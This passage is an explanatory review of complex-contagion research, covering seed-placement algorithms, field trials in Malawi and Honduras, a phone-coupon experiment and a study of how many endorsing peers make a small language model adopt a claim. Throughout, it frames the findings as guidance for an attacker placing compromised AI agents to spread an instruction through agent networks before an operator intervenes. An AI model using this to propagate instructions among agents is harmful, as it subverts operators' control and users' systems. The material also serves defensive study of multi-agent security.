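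Two studies of other threshold models also found cases where an uneven split spreads adoption furthest. *Optimal modularity in complex contagion* (2018) examines a network of 25,600 agents in 160 equal communities and varies how unevenly the seeds are distributed among them. When the seeds are spread almost evenly, no community has enough for adoption to spread through it. When the split is very uneven, adoption spreads through the heavily seeded communities, but they don't produce enough adopters to convert the others. Large cascades occur at intermediate unevenness, where the first communities to adopt can convert those that had almost enough seeds, which then help convert communities with even fewer.

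In *Impact of Community Structure on Cascades*, Moharrami, Subramanian and colleagues (2016) model agents who adopt once a quarter of their contacts have. They compute the final spread in two sparse communities from equations that hold for large networks. When the two communities are similar, 5% of agents are seeds, and agents have on average one contact in the other community, putting all the seeds in one community works best. In a less symmetric case, agents have on average 17 contacts inside the first community and 12 inside the second, and the seeds are the agents with the most contacts. Of the splits they tried there, only 25% of the seeds in the first community and 75% in the second sets off a global cascade, while an equal split and putting every seed in the first both fail. In the successful case, adoption almost stops, then spreads through the second community and back into the first.

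Adoption spreads across bridges more easily in this model than under the r-threshold rule. An agent with four or fewer contacts adopts once one of them has, so a single bridge can convert it.

### An algorithm for dividing the seeds

If parts of a network have almost no links between them, the attacker has to decide how many seeds each part gets. Schoenebeck and colleagues solve this with dynamic programming, which builds the answer for the whole network from answers for smaller pieces.

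Their algorithm first cuts the hierarchy of groups wherever links are so rare that none are likely to exist. Each remaining part is dense enough for the theorem, so any seeds given to it should all go in its best community. Let h_i(j) be the expected number of adopters when part i receives j seeds in this way, and let H_i(k) be the best result from dividing k seeds among the first i parts. Then H_1(k) = h_1(k), and for each further part

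H_i(k) = max over j from 0 to k of [H_{i−1}(k − j) + h_i(j)].

The algorithm works through the groups in order and records the best division for every k. The number of spread calculations grows only in proportion to the number of groups times the square of the number of seeds.

Suppose an attacker has six seeds to place among three of the 10,000-agent communities, with no bridges between them. With two seeds in each, the attacker would take 1.73 communities on average. With three seeds in each of two communities, the average would be 1.88, so it is better to leave the third alone. With all six in one community, the attacker could take at most one.

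Schoenebeck and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the best placement if every link probability is either well above n^(−(1+1/r)), where the theorem applies, or well below n^(−2). A network of n agents has fewer than n² pairs, so in the lower range the expected number of links between parts shrinks to zero as n grows, and the parts really are separate.

They leave the range between the two open. With two communities of 10,000 agents and r = 2, that range runs from less than one expected bridge to a few dozen, though these are order-of-magnitude estimates. In the example of the two fully linked teams, a single bridge is enough for a lone seed to add a whole team of adopters. An algorithm that treated the teams as separate would count only one adopter for that seed.

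Torrisi and colleagues find that their two communities fall together or not at all, but they note that one can fall without the other when the links between the communities are negligible compared with the links within them. Each community may then behave as if it were isolated.

### Why no algorithm works in general

The algorithm relies on all agents having the same threshold. When thresholds differ, Schoenebeck and Tao's earlier hardness result applies, and choosing seeds is as hard to approximate as it is on networks in general.

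Schoenebeck and Tao prove it by turning vertex cover, a known hard problem, into a seeding problem. In vertex cover, the task is to choose a given number of points in a graph so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end. They turn each point into a tight community and each line into several layers of agents that run across all the communities. They set the thresholds so that the spread passes a line's layers only if it has passed all the earlier layers and the attacker has put enough seeds in one of the two communities at the line's ends. A block containing nearly all the network's agents follows the last layer.

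If the seeded communities form a cover, the spread passes every layer and reaches the block. When no cover exists, the spread stalls before the block whichever seeds are chosen. The final spread differs so much between these cases that even a very rough approximation of its size would show whether a cover exists, and so solve vertex cover.

The construction depends on thresholds tuned separately for each layer, which real agent networks are unlikely to have. Schoenebeck and Tao also prove the result for agents that all have the same threshold, but that proof relies on finely tuned link weights instead. Schoenebeck and colleagues say it is unknown whether the problem stays hard when all thresholds are equal and the links are random and unweighted. An attacker facing a fairly ordinary network may therefore still have an efficient method.

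### Seeding one behavioural community at a time

The groups on an organisation chart may not be the groups that adopt a behaviour together. *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (Jackson and Storms, 2017) defines communities by how their agents can behave. In its model, an agent adopts a behaviour once at least a fraction θ of its contacts have adopted it. A set of adopters is a *convention* if every agent in it has at least that fraction of its contacts in the set and every agent outside it has less, so no agent has a reason to change. Two agents belong to the same *atom* if they behave alike in every convention.

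Atoms depend on θ as well as on the links. Jackson and Storms compared the atoms in a high-school friendship network with the communities that a standard detection method finds. The atoms were smaller than those communities when θ was about a half, and cut across them when θ was a quarter. They also prove that under an absolute threshold, such as two contacts regardless of how many an agent has, the entire network becomes one atom once links between its groups are common enough. We therefore cannot tell from the number of links between two teams whether they are separate unless we also know the agents' threshold.

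Their seeding rule finds the fewest seeds that would convert all of each atom. It then seeds atoms in decreasing order of size divided by that number, skipping any that need more seeds than remain. For example, if atoms of 30, 12 and 40 agents need three, two and eight seeds, the ratios are 10, 6 and 5. An attacker with five seeds would seed the first two atoms and convert 42 agents. Any seeds left over go to random agents that the earlier seeds would not have converted.

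Jackson and Storms tested the rule with θ = 1/2 on simulated networks of 20 to 90 agents, which were small enough to find the best placement by brute force. Across the settings they tried, the rule achieved on average 68% to 86% of the best possible spread, and random seeding achieved 30% to 62%. They then varied θ in networks of 35 agents. At low thresholds almost any placement produces wide spread, and at very high ones even the best placement produces little. The rule's advantage was largest at middling thresholds, where concentrating seeds within an atom matters most.

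These simulations support putting enough seeds in one group to convert it, but not putting every seed there. Once the rule has placed enough seeds to convert the first group, it moves to another, much as an attacker targeting two separate teams should.

### Clustered seeds that stall on real networks

In *Influence maximization under limited network information*, Ou, Buskens and colleagues (2022) compared clustered seeds with better-connected, more scattered ones on ten real networks and three synthetic ones. The real networks had about 100 to 7,600 members and included two schools, Facebook friendships, email within a research institution and trust between Bitcoin users. Everyone in a network had the same threshold, between 15% and 60% of their contacts, and the seeds made up 3% to 10% of the network. They ran each combination of network, threshold, seed count and method 10,000 times.

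The clustered method assumes that the number of contacts is known for a random 30% of members. It seeds the one with the most contacts, then picks the remaining seeds at random from that member's contacts. The alternative asks a random 15% of members to name one contact each, then seeds the best-connected of the people named. Well-connected people are named more often, so this method finds them without a map of the network.

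The second method, which scatters the seeds, did better in most cases on nine of the ten real networks. On some of the large online networks it converted nearly everyone, while the clustered seeds converted hardly anyone beyond themselves. In an example run, Ou and colleagues seeded 5% of the 134 students in the high-school network. At a threshold of 30%, the scattered seeds reached 72% of the students. The clustered seeds quickly converted the students around them but stalled where links to the rest of the school were sparse. At 40%, the scattered seeds converted nobody nearby, and the clustered seeds did slightly better by converting a few of their direct contacts.

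The primary school was an exception. Clustered seeds won there, where most people had around 50 contacts and the groups were much less separate than in the high school. They also won on a synthetic small-world network, in which almost everyone had ten contacts and neighbouring groups overlapped. Ou and colleagues conclude that clustered seeds need a fairly uniform network with enough links between groups for the spread to continue. They attribute the other method's success to its seeds being "partly connected", meaning close enough to reinforce one another but not all in the same place.

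However, their two methods also differ in how many contacts the seeds have. The clustered method chooses only its first seed for being well connected, while the other chooses every seed that way. This difference matters more when thresholds are fractional. At a threshold of 30%, a hub with 100 contacts adopts only after 30 of them have, so it can block the spread unless it is a seed itself. Random seeds, which are scattered but not chosen for their contacts, ranked below clustered seeds in Ou and colleagues' summaries for both the small offline networks and the large online ones.

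## Adoption with chance in it, on clustered and random networks

Under a fixed threshold, an agent with one too few adopting contacts never adopts. But people sometimes act on a single recommendation, and a language model may accept a message it would decline on another try, because it usually picks its words partly at random. If agents adopt below the threshold often enough, compromised agents no longer need to reinforce one another, and an attacker can spread them across the network.

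Most research on the subject compares clustered networks with random ones and keeps the seeds together. It is still relevant to seed placement, because the chance of adopting after a single exposure determines how much reinforcement helps, whether the comparison is between networks or between placements.

### Why long links fail under a fixed threshold

In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that whatever spreads between people travels furthest through weak ties, which tend to connect people with few friends in common. Centola and Macy argue that his claim doesn't hold for complex contagions. They illustrate this with the ring described earlier, where each agent has two contacts on either side and r = 2.

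A single long link across this ring is a shortcut for a simple contagion. With a threshold of r = 2, a shortcut takes three overlapping links, like the three bridges between two teams in the earlier example. In general, the first agent on the far side needs r long links, the next needs r − 1, and so on down to one, for a total of r(r + 1)/2. That is 6 links for r = 3 and 10 for r = 4.

Random rewiring rarely puts three links in the right places to form a shortcut. It also removes a short link for every long one it adds, and in this ring the spread needs all three links that connect each neighbourhood to the next. Rewiring therefore tends to break the ring before it builds a shortcut. If agents have ten contacts each, 15 links carry the spread between neighbourhoods, so moderate rewiring can help it.

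Centola and Macy confirmed this on a grid of 40,000 agents with eight contacts each. At a threshold of two, rewiring a few links at random had no effect and rewiring more sped up the spread, but the spread failed once about 10% of links were rewired. At a threshold of three, it failed at about 3%. In every run, either at least 99% of agents adopted or fewer than 1% did. On a network with hubs, spread failed with even less rewiring. At a threshold of two, rewiring more than 0.1% of the links stopped nearly all of it.

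For every threshold above one, the simulations seeded an agent together with all its contacts. They therefore show which networks suit clustered seeds, but not whether dispersed seeds would have done worse.

Even a bridge with enough links may carry the spread in only one direction. In the earlier example of two fully linked teams, the links A–X, B–X and A–Y carried it both ways. If A–Y is replaced by a link from Y to C, another member of the first team, the first team can still convert the second, but the second can't convert the first because nobody in the first team has two contacts in the second. Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025), in *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, found that such one-way routes become more common as thresholds rise, whether the seeds are clustered or random. They measured the direction of spread for each kind of seeding but did not compare how many adopters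 each produced. Their result matters most to an attacker who puts every seed in one community, since the spread may be unable to leave that community even if its bridges could carry spread in from outside.

### A small chance of adopting early

In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel, Rahimian and Sen change one assumption by letting an agent with only one adopting contact adopt with a small probability q in each round. An agent with two adopting contacts still adopts for certain. They compare the ring with a rewired version that keeps the links between immediate neighbours and replaces the rest with random ones, so agents still have four contacts on average.

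On the original ring of n agents, the spread takes at least about n/4 rounds even if every early adoption succeeds, because it can advance only two places in each direction per round. On the rewired ring, it starts more slowly. The block of adopters grows from two adjacent seeds by one agent at a time, whenever a neighbour happens to adopt early. Each new adopter also has about two random links to distant agents. Once the block has grown to roughly √n agents, two of those links probably lead to the same distant agent, as in the birthday problem. That agent is then certain to adopt, and it starts a new block.

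Apart from slowly growing factors, the whole process takes at most about √n/q rounds. The rewired ring is therefore faster in large networks if q is well above 1/√n, which is one in a thousand for a million agents. For a threshold of r, that level becomes n^(−1/r), or one in a hundred for a million agents when r = 3. In Eckles and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 agents and a threshold of two, spread was faster with random links once q exceeded 0.0074.

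Centola and Macy's mechanism still operates when few links are rewired. If far fewer than √n links have moved, the ring has gaps but too few long links to make up for them, so the spread slows.

Eckles and colleagues also ran simulations on hundreds of real social networks, including 175 Chinese villages and 40 American colleges. Each run started from two adjacent seeds, with q = 0.05. In every collection of networks, rewiring 10% of the links shortened the average time to reach 90% of people. In the Chinese villages, adding 10% more links at random sped up the spread more than adding 25% more links between people who already shared a contact.

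These results are about how fast the instruction spreads. If adopters never stop passing it on, and their contacts get a fresh chance to accept it in every round, then every agent in a connected network eventually adopts, so σ(S) is the same wherever the seeds are placed. Placement then affects only how many agents adopt before somebody notices and intervenes, which may be what matters most to an operator who can shut the network down.

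Centola and Macy also tested a version with chance in it, and found that rewiring still slowed the spread and eventually stopped it. Their agents decided at every step regardless of what they had done before, so an agent that adopted early by luck was likely to drop the behaviour again. Eckles and colleagues note that their own result needs some persistence, and they prove the result for adopters that revert with a probability well below 1/√n per round. An AI agent that saves the instruction to its memory would be persistent in this sense. One that starts each round with an empty memory and judges only by its contacts' current messages would be closer to Centola and Macy's agents.

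### Reach against reinforcement

Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2025), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, let chance affect adoption both below and above the threshold. Their model has four main quantities:

- p1, the base rate, is the chance that an exposure succeeds while the agent has met fewer than i different adopters.
- p2, the reinforced rate, is the chance that an exposure succeeds from the i-th adopter onwards.
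- i is the reinforcement threshold, which plays the part of r.
- T, the time of influence, is the number of rounds for which an adopter can influence its contacts.

The r-threshold rule is the case p1 = 0 and p2 = 1, and any case with p1 = p2 is a simple contagion. If i = 2 and T = 1, each adopting contact gets one try, so an agent with one such contact adopts with probability p1, and an agent with two adopts with probability 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2).

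Wan and colleagues compare a ring, where each agent is linked to its k nearest neighbours, with a random network in which agents have equally many contacts. With k = 8 and two adjacent seeds, the seeds expose eight other agents on the ring, and six of those get reinforcement by hearing from both. On a large random network, the seeds reach 14 agents, but almost certainly none of them hears from both.

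With p1 = 0.05 and p2 = 0.8, the seeds convert on average 5.0 agents in the first step on the ring and 0.7 on the random network. With p1 = 0.2 and p2 = 0.25, they convert 2.8 on either network. (These averages are a new calculation from the model.) Yet in Wan and colleagues' simulations, the second behaviour spreads much better on the random network. A new adopter there has seven other contacts, nearly all unexposed, and converts 1.4 of them on average, whereas on the ring many of a new adopter's contacts have already adopted or declined.

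On a random network, then, the spread can sustain itself if each adopter converts at least one more agent on average. This requires p1 to be at least

1 − (1 − 1/(k − 1))^(1/T).

With eight contacts per agent, the required p1 on the random network is 14% if adopters are influential for one round and 3% if they are influential for five. This threshold does not depend on p2, because agents in a sparse random network rarely hear from two adopters early on. On the ring, a high p2 can keep the spread going even when p1 is close to zero.

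These two requirements divide the possible values of p1 and p2 into four regions.

| Base rate p1 | Reinforced rate p2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Spreads further on the clustered network |
| High enough for the random network | Too low for the clustered network | Spreads further on the random network |
| High | High | Reaches nearly everyone on both, but sooner on the random network |
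| Low | Low | Spreads little on either |

Wan and colleagues simulated each combination 100 times on both kinds of network. They counted one kind as spreading adoption further if its average number of final adopters was higher by at least 5% of the network. Clustered networks spread adoption further in at most 22% of the combinations in which p2 was at least p1. This maximum occurred with ten contacts per agent, i = 2 and T = 1. The share fell when agents needed more reinforcement or stayed influential for longer. When adopters stayed influential for the whole simulation, clustered networks had an advantage only if p1 was practically zero.

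The smallest ratio of p2 to p1 at which a clustered network spread behaviour better than a random one was 1.90. Wan and colleagues note that studies of people rarely find ratios above two, so they expect random networks to spread most human behaviour at least as well as clustered ones. But a high ratio isn't enough by itself. If p1 = 0.01 and p2 = 0.05, the ratio is five, but two adjacent seeds on a ring where each agent has eight contacts would convert fewer than 0.4 agents on average in the first step, and the spread would soon die out.

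The 22% figure is a share of possible combinations, so it gives little indication of how often real agents fall among them. Developers can also influence which combination their agents have. Clustering helps the spread most when agents almost never act on a single message and nearly always act on two, and the agents that Banerjee and Moghaddas tested tend toward this pattern. The figure also comes from rings, where a few agents that decline can stop the spread. On a grid the spread can go around them, and Wan and colleagues found that clustering helped over a larger range of combinations there.

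Their model also helps explain earlier findings. They reran Centola and Macy's test with chance added, but with adopters that could not revert. Heavy rewiring slowed the spread when agents had a 1.8% chance of adopting after one contact, and sped it up when they had a 12% chance. They also simulated a 2010 experiment by Centola, in which people joined an online health forum more often in clustered communities than in random ones. The experiment's small grids, few contacts and brief email notices all favour clustering. For middling values, such as p1 = 0.2 with p2 between 0.4 and 0.8, either kind of network could win a single run, and the experiment compared only six of each. It also started every network from one seed, so it could not compare seed placements.

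### Neighbouring seeds and random seeds

In their appendix, Wan and colleagues keep the network fixed and change where the seeds are placed. They compare neighbouring seeds (a random agent and some of its contacts) with seeds drawn at random from the whole network. All agents have eight contacts, and T = 1.

On the ring and the grid, neighbouring seeds spread the behaviour further when p1 was low, and random seeds spread it further when p1 was higher. On the random network, random seeds had a slight advantage. On the ring, it made very little difference whether the neighbouring seeds were next to each other or merely contacts.

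The first step shows why the ranking changes. On the ring with i = 2, two adjacent seeds share six contacts and have one more each, while two distant seeds have 16 contacts in total and share none. The table gives the average number of agents each pair converts in that step when p2 = 0.5 (again a new calculation).

| Base rate p1 | Two adjacent seeds | Two distant seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
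| 0.1 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 |

The two placements give equal results at p1 = 0.27. This value falls to 0.16 if p2 is only 0.25 and rises to 0.43 if p2 is 1. The calculation is the same first-step test as before, adjusted for the link between the adjacent seeds.

The first step may understate how far the instruction can spread from distant seeds. A lone seed that converts two or three of its contacts creates reinforcement around itself, so the spread can continue much as it would from neighbouring seeds. Two such patches on the ring can grow from four edges, twice as many as a single patch. The main obstacle is that a lone seed may convert nobody. With eight contacts and one round of influence, this happens 92% of the time if p1 = 0.01, 43% if p1 = 0.1 and 6% if p1 = 0.3.

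On a random network, neighbouring seeds have almost no contacts in common, so placing seeds next to each other reduces their reach without adding reinforcement. Two linked seeds expose 14 agents, while two unlinked seeds expose 16.

Fractional thresholds can let some agents adopt after one exposure without any randomness. In the high school that Ou and colleagues studied, a student with three contacts would adopt after one of them had adopted if the threshold was 30%, but would need two if it was 40%. This may partly explain why scattered seeds reached most of the school at 30% but converted nobody nearby at 40%.

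Early adoption also weakens the case for putting every seed in one community, even on the networks that Schoenebeck and colleagues studied. Their theorem assumes that p1 = 0. The links inside each community are random, so the condition for self-sustaining spread on a random network applies there too, at least roughly. In the worked example with 100 contacts per agent, a lone seed could start a self-sustaining spread once p1 exceeded about 1%, even if each exposure had only one chance to succeed. With the 1,000 or so contacts per agent that the theorem requires when r = 4, a p1 of about 0.1% would be enough.

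Suppose p1 is 2% in the example with 100 contacts. The spread from a single seed then dies out at most about 20% of the time. If there are four such communities with no links between them, placing one seed in each starts a large spread in at least 3.2 communities on average. Placing all four seeds in one community can start a large spread only there. Under the fixed threshold, one seed in each of four communities never converted anyone.

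## Field experiments that placed two seeds close together

Two seeds spread a behavior further when they have contacts in common if people need to hear from two contacts before they act, but further when they are apart if one contact is enough. *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) reports a field trial in 200 Malawian villages designed around this difference. Agricultural officers trained two farmers in each village, the seeds, in pit planting, which means sowing maize in shallow pits that hold water. Only 9 of 4,004 farmers used the method beforehand, although it raised the trained farmers' yields by 44%. The trial varied only how the seeds were chosen.

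### Two farmers, together or apart

Beaman and colleagues illustrate the choice of two seeds with a network of eight farmers. Farmers 1, 2 and 3 all know one another, and farmer 6 knows farmers 4, 5, 7 and 8. If one informed contact is enough, the best pair is farmer 6 and any one of the first three, because together they inform everyone in a single round. The second seed is more useful in the other group because, next to farmer 6, it would mostly repeat what farmer 6 already passes on.

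If every farmer needs two informed contacts to learn, the two trained farmers must share a contact for the spread to start. When farmers 5 and 8 are trained, farmer 6, who knows both, learns in the first round, and farmers 4 and 7 learn in the second. The spread then stops, having reached three of the six untrained farmers. No pair reaches more, and about 40% of the possible pairs reach nobody. The second seed can either reach a different part of the network or reinforce the first seed, the trade-off Wan and colleagues describe.

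To find the best pair in a real village, Beaman and colleagues first asked households whom they consulted about farming. They then simulated the spread from every possible pair 2,000 times. They gave each farmer a random threshold, which averaged about one contact in one version and about two in the other. They used each version to choose the seeds in 50 villages. In another 50, they used the two-contact version but guessed the links from the distance between people's plots. In the last 50, the officers picked two farmers as they normally would.

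| Method of choosing the pair | Average contacts of each farmer | Households linked to both |
|---|---|---|
| Two-contact model | 17.5 and 13.4 | 18% |
| One-contact model | 16.6 and 6.7 | 6% |
| Two-contact model with guessed links | 9.5 and 6.3 | 10% |
| Officers' choice | 13.3 and 9.8 | not given |

The two-contact model picked two farmers near the centre of the village, and the one-contact model usually picked one at the centre and one further out. The guessed links produced pairs of farmers who were close to each other but not central.

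### Adoption in the Malawian villages

The next table shows the share of villages where at least one untrained farmer in the survey adopted pit planting, and the share of untrained farmers who adopted it. Brackets show the difference from the officers' villages, with its standard error. Year 3 covers only 141 villages because one district started late.

| Method | Villages with an adopter, year 2 | Villages with an adopter, year 3 | Farmers adopting, year 2 | Farmers adopting, year 3 |
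|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' choice | 42% | 54% | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| Two-contact model | 67% (+25 ± 9) | 85% (+30 ± 10) | 7.4% (+3.6 ± 1.6) | 11.1% (+3.6 ± 2.6) |
| One-contact model | 58% (+16 ± 10) | 73% (+19 ± 11) | 7.4% (+3.6 ± 1.7) | 8.1% (+0.6 ± 2.2) |
| Guessed links | 53% (+11 ± 10) | 73% (+19 ± 11) | 7.6% (+3.8 ± 2.7) | 8.8% (+1.3 ± 3.4) |

A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance. By that standard, the two-contact pairs were clearly better than the officers' pairs at getting adoption started in both years. In year 2, both the two-contact and the one-contact pairs produced clearly higher adoption rates than the officers' pairs. The other differences from the officers' villages are less certain.

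None of the differences among the three model-based methods is statistically clear. The share of villages where adoption started was about 10 percentage points higher with two-contact pairs than with one-contact pairs in year 2 (p = 0.30) and 12 points higher in year 3 (p = 0.24). The adoption rates were the same in year 2 and differed by 3 points in year 3 (p = 0.17). So the trial gives good evidence that close, central pairs outperform the officers' usual choice, but only weak evidence that they outperform pairs placed apart.

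The clearest sign of a difference comes from villages where few farmers had ever tried pit planting. Among these, adoption in year 3 was 8.3 points higher in villages with two-contact pairs than in the officers' villages, and 2.1 points higher in villages with one-contact pairs (p = 0.03). Beaman and colleagues expected the largest gain in such places, where farmers had the most to learn. However, this is one of several subgroup comparisons, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

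The methods are hard to tell apart partly because they often selected some of the same farmers. Beaman and colleagues (2020) report in the working-paper version that in half of the villages, at least one farmer was the best choice under more than one method.

Even a clear win for the two-contact pairs would not show whether closeness or popularity was responsible, because those farmers also had many contacts. The two farmers' contacts, counting shared ones twice, total about 31 for a two-contact pair, 23 for a one-contact pair and 16 for a pair from the guessed links. The guessed-link pairs are the most useful for separating closeness from reach. They had far fewer contacts than the officers' pairs and tended to be poorer farmers with less land, yet they did at least as well on all four measures. This would be expected if sharing contacts helps, but all four differences are within two standard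 errors.

Beaman and colleagues also compared the results with their simulations. If one contact were enough, the simulations predicted some spread in at least 85% of villages by year 2, whichever pair the officers trained. If farmers needed about two contacts, the prediction was 70% for villages with the two-contact pairs and under half for the others. The observed figures are closer to the second set of predictions. But the simulations count informed farmers, who may still decide against digging pits, so low adoption alone doesn't show that farmers needed two contacts.

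### Why two reports may be enough when one is not

Beaman and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing households linked to trained farmers with households in similar positions whose contacts happened not to be trained. In the first year, a link to one trained farmer barely changed a household's chance of having heard of pit planting (+0.2 percentage points), while links to both trained farmers raised it by 8.4 points, from a base of 22%. The difference between one link and two is statistically significant (p = 0.02).

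The evidence on adoption itself is weaker. In year 2, one link raised adoption by 1.2 percentage points and two links raised it by 3.9, from a base of 4.4%. The estimate for two links passes the first-step test because it is more than twice the estimate for one. But it exceeds that threshold by only 1.5 points, with a standard error of roughly 3 (a new calculation from the published figures), and by year 3 the gap had mostly gone.

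The working paper explains why a farmer might need two contacts. Suppose pit planting pays back 1.3 times its cost if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and a farmer starts out thinking the two equally likely. The farmer should adopt only if the chance of success is above 1/1.3, or 77%. One favourable report from a contact who is right 70% of the time raises that chance to 70%, which isn't enough. Two such reports raise it to

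0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84%,

which is. In this example, one contact is enough if contacts are right more than 77% of the time, two are enough between 65% and 77%, and below 65% a farmer needs at least three.

The calculation treats the two reports as independent, and Beaman and colleagues assume that farmers do too, even when both contacts learned from the same source. An AI agent that counted endorsements this way would make a worse mistake, because two compromised agents repeating one attacker's instruction provide no more evidence than one.

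### Well-connected seeds with nobody to reinforce them

Kim, Hwong and colleagues ran a trial in Honduras to test whether well-connected people make good seeds (*Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, 2015). They randomly assigned villages to different ways of choosing the first people to approach about a health product, either multivitamins or chlorine for purifying water. Villagers adopted a product by redeeming a ticket for it.

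Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence "Paradox"*, reanalysed the nine villages for each product in which the researchers had approached the 5% of people whom others named most often. Chlorine uptake was lower in villages where links were concentrated on a few people. For multivitamins, the relationship was flat or slightly positive, and one village accounted for most of the slope.

Hsiao and Christakis infer that people needed more reinforcement to adopt chlorine than multivitamins, mainly because fewer people adopted it (about 55%, against 61% to 74% for multivitamins). Lower adoption is indirect evidence of a threshold, since people may also decline a product because they dislike it. With nine villages per product, some other difference between villages could also explain the results, although the chlorine result held when they controlled for village size.

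They therefore added simulations with 100 agents, an average of seven contacts each, and the ten best-connected agents as seeds. An agent adopted once 15% of its contacts had. On a random network everyone adopted, but on a network with strongly concentrated links only slightly more than half did. Hsiao and Christakis argue that when most links lead to hubs, the hubs' contacts have few links to one another, so they can't reinforce each other and adoption stalls. (At a 15% threshold, an agent with six or fewer contacts needs only one adopter, so reinforcement matters less here than under an r-threshold rule with r = 2.)

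The abstract says that targeting well-connected people, or hubs, may fail "when those individuals are clustered together". This seems to contradict the Malawian result, where close, central pairs did best. But in the simulations, adoption was higher on networks where hubs had more links to other hubs. Concentrating the links reduced those connections and led to what Hsiao and Christakis call a "wide but shallow spread". In the field data, chlorine uptake was almost unrelated to how often hubs were linked to each other. Uptake of multivitamins, which supposedly needed less reinforcement, did fall as those links became more common.

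The two trials are compatible if spread depends on who the seeds' contacts know. When r = 2, two hubs at first convert only the contacts they share, and the spread continues only if those converts have enough contacts in common with one another or with the hubs. The Malawi trial chose its two-contact pairs by simulating spread on the actual village network, which would have ruled out a pair of popular farmers if the spread stopped at their contacts. Choosing people by their number of contacts, as in Honduras, does not check for this.

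Beaman and colleagues randomly varied the seeds' positions across similar villages, while Hsiao and Christakis mostly compared villages that had different networks but seeds chosen by the same rule. Their study therefore gives reason for caution about relying on hubs, but it doesn't test whether two seeds work better close together or far apart.

### One friend or two

*Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (Lee, Lazer and Riedl, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that isolated the effect of a second contact. The researchers used calls and texts to identify friends in a mobile phone network of 48 million people. They randomly exposed customers to one or two friends whom the company had encouraged to share a coupon for mobile data. The analysis covers 2.5 million customers.

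Because people who redeem coupons may have friends with similar tastes, Lee and colleagues based their main estimates on the part of the friends' behaviour that the random encouragement caused. One friend who had redeemed the coupon raised a customer's chance of redeeming it within a week by 1.0 percentage point (standard error 0.1). Two such friends raised it by 6.0 points (standard error 1.2). If the two friends had acted independently, the increase would have been about 2 points, so reinforcement roughly tripled the effect.

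This passes the first-step test by a wide margin. Even in a plain regression that doesn't use the random encouragement, adoption is 3.8 times as likely with two active friends as with one. But such a large jump is unusual. In their supplement, Lee and colleagues compare their result with six earlier studies, and only one, which measured a correlation, found that a second contact multiplied the chance of adoption.

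According to the supplement, a company probably could not profit by giving coupons to pairs of customers with friends in common, because both seeds have to use the coupon before their shared friends get any reinforcement. If each seed uses it 10% of the time, a shared friend has two active contacts only 1% of the time. The adoption rate from double exposure is proportional to the square of the seeds' own adoption rate, so if seeds become half as likely to adopt, reinforcement has to be four times as strong to compensate.

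Shared friends were also rare, with only 2.2% of customers linked to at least one seed in a pair being linked to both. Lee and colleagues conclude that clustered targeting is unlikely to beat random seeding under these conditions, though their calculation covers only the seeds' direct contacts.

The measured effect of encouragement slightly strengthens the case for placing seeds close together. Having two encouraged friends, whether or not they redeemed their own coupons, raised redemption by 0.40 points, compared with 0.07 for one. A friend shared by both seeds therefore added much more to expected redemptions than two friends connected to one seed each. But with an overlap of 2.2%, a pair of seeds would still gain only about 8% more first-step adopters than a pair with no shared friends (again, this report's own calculation).

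### Compromised agents as seeds

A compromised agent differs from a customer with a coupon in that it carries the instruction from the start. This makes the coupon experiment's case for clustering stronger. Let a be the chance that a seed becomes active, and use the estimates of 1 point for one active contact and 6 for two. A contact shared by two seeds then has an expected increase of

2a(1 − a) × 1 + a² × 6 = 2a + 4a² points,

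while two contacts with one seed each have a combined increase of 2a. At a = 0.1 the shared contact is ahead by only 0.24 to 0.20. At a = 1, which is the case for compromised agents, it is ahead by 6 to 2. An attacker also controls what the seeds send, whereas Lee, Lazer and Riedl pointed out in an earlier draft, *Complex Contagion in Viral Marketing* (2022), that a marketer can't directly control customers' messages to their friends. The overlap between contacts may be larger too, since members of an agent team often read the same channel.

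The Malawian simulations also suggest that an attacker with two seeds should place them together when the agents' threshold is unknown. If farmers needed only one contact, the two-contact pairs, which were placed together, and the one-contact pairs each started some spread by year 2 in 94% of villages. If farmers needed about two, the two-contact pairs started it in 70% of villages and the one-contact pairs in fewer than half. This reasoning applies to a connected network in which adopters keep passing the instruction on, but not to separate teams like those in the earlier examples.

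These arguments about placement depend on links and thresholds, so they apply to programs as well as to farmers, but the thresholds themselves don't carry over. A farmer's threshold reflects the labour of digging pits and the risk to a harvest, and a phone customer's reflects the appeal of cheap data. A language-model agent may respond to a second endorsement more strongly than either, or not at all. It may also refuse a harmful instruction no matter how many contacts repeat it. Neither trial could measure this, because the behaviours they studied were benign and nobody was trying to stop them.

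Every village in the Malawi trial had exactly two seeds, so the trial can't show how an attacker with more seeds should divide them among teams.

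## Language-model agents that adopt a claim after several peers endorse it

Banerjee and Moghaddas directly measured how many contacts a language-model agent needs before it adopts a claim, which the Malawian trial could only infer for farmers. Most of their experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They repeated the experiments with another small model, Mistral-7B, and with a second kind of claim.

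### Reading the adoption curve

In each trial, the model received a short description of the character it should play, a claim such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston", and how many of its ten peers had accepted the claim. According to the prompt, the other peers had not commented, so none had argued against the claim. The model had to answer ADOPT or DECLINE.

Banerjee and Moghaddas did not need to collect many answers and count them, because a language model gives a score to every fragment of text that could come next. If a is the score for the first fragment of ADOPT and d the score for the first fragment of DECLINE, the probability of adoption is

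1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d))).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 for ADOPT gives 88%. The formula compares only these two answers, so it would not detect an agent that preferred to refuse or ask for evidence.

Repeating this for 0 to 10 endorsing peers gives an adoption curve. The curves were S-shaped, so adoption changed little at first, rose steeply over a few peers, and then leveled off. The threshold is the number of peers at which the curve crosses 50% adoption, and it can fall between whole numbers.

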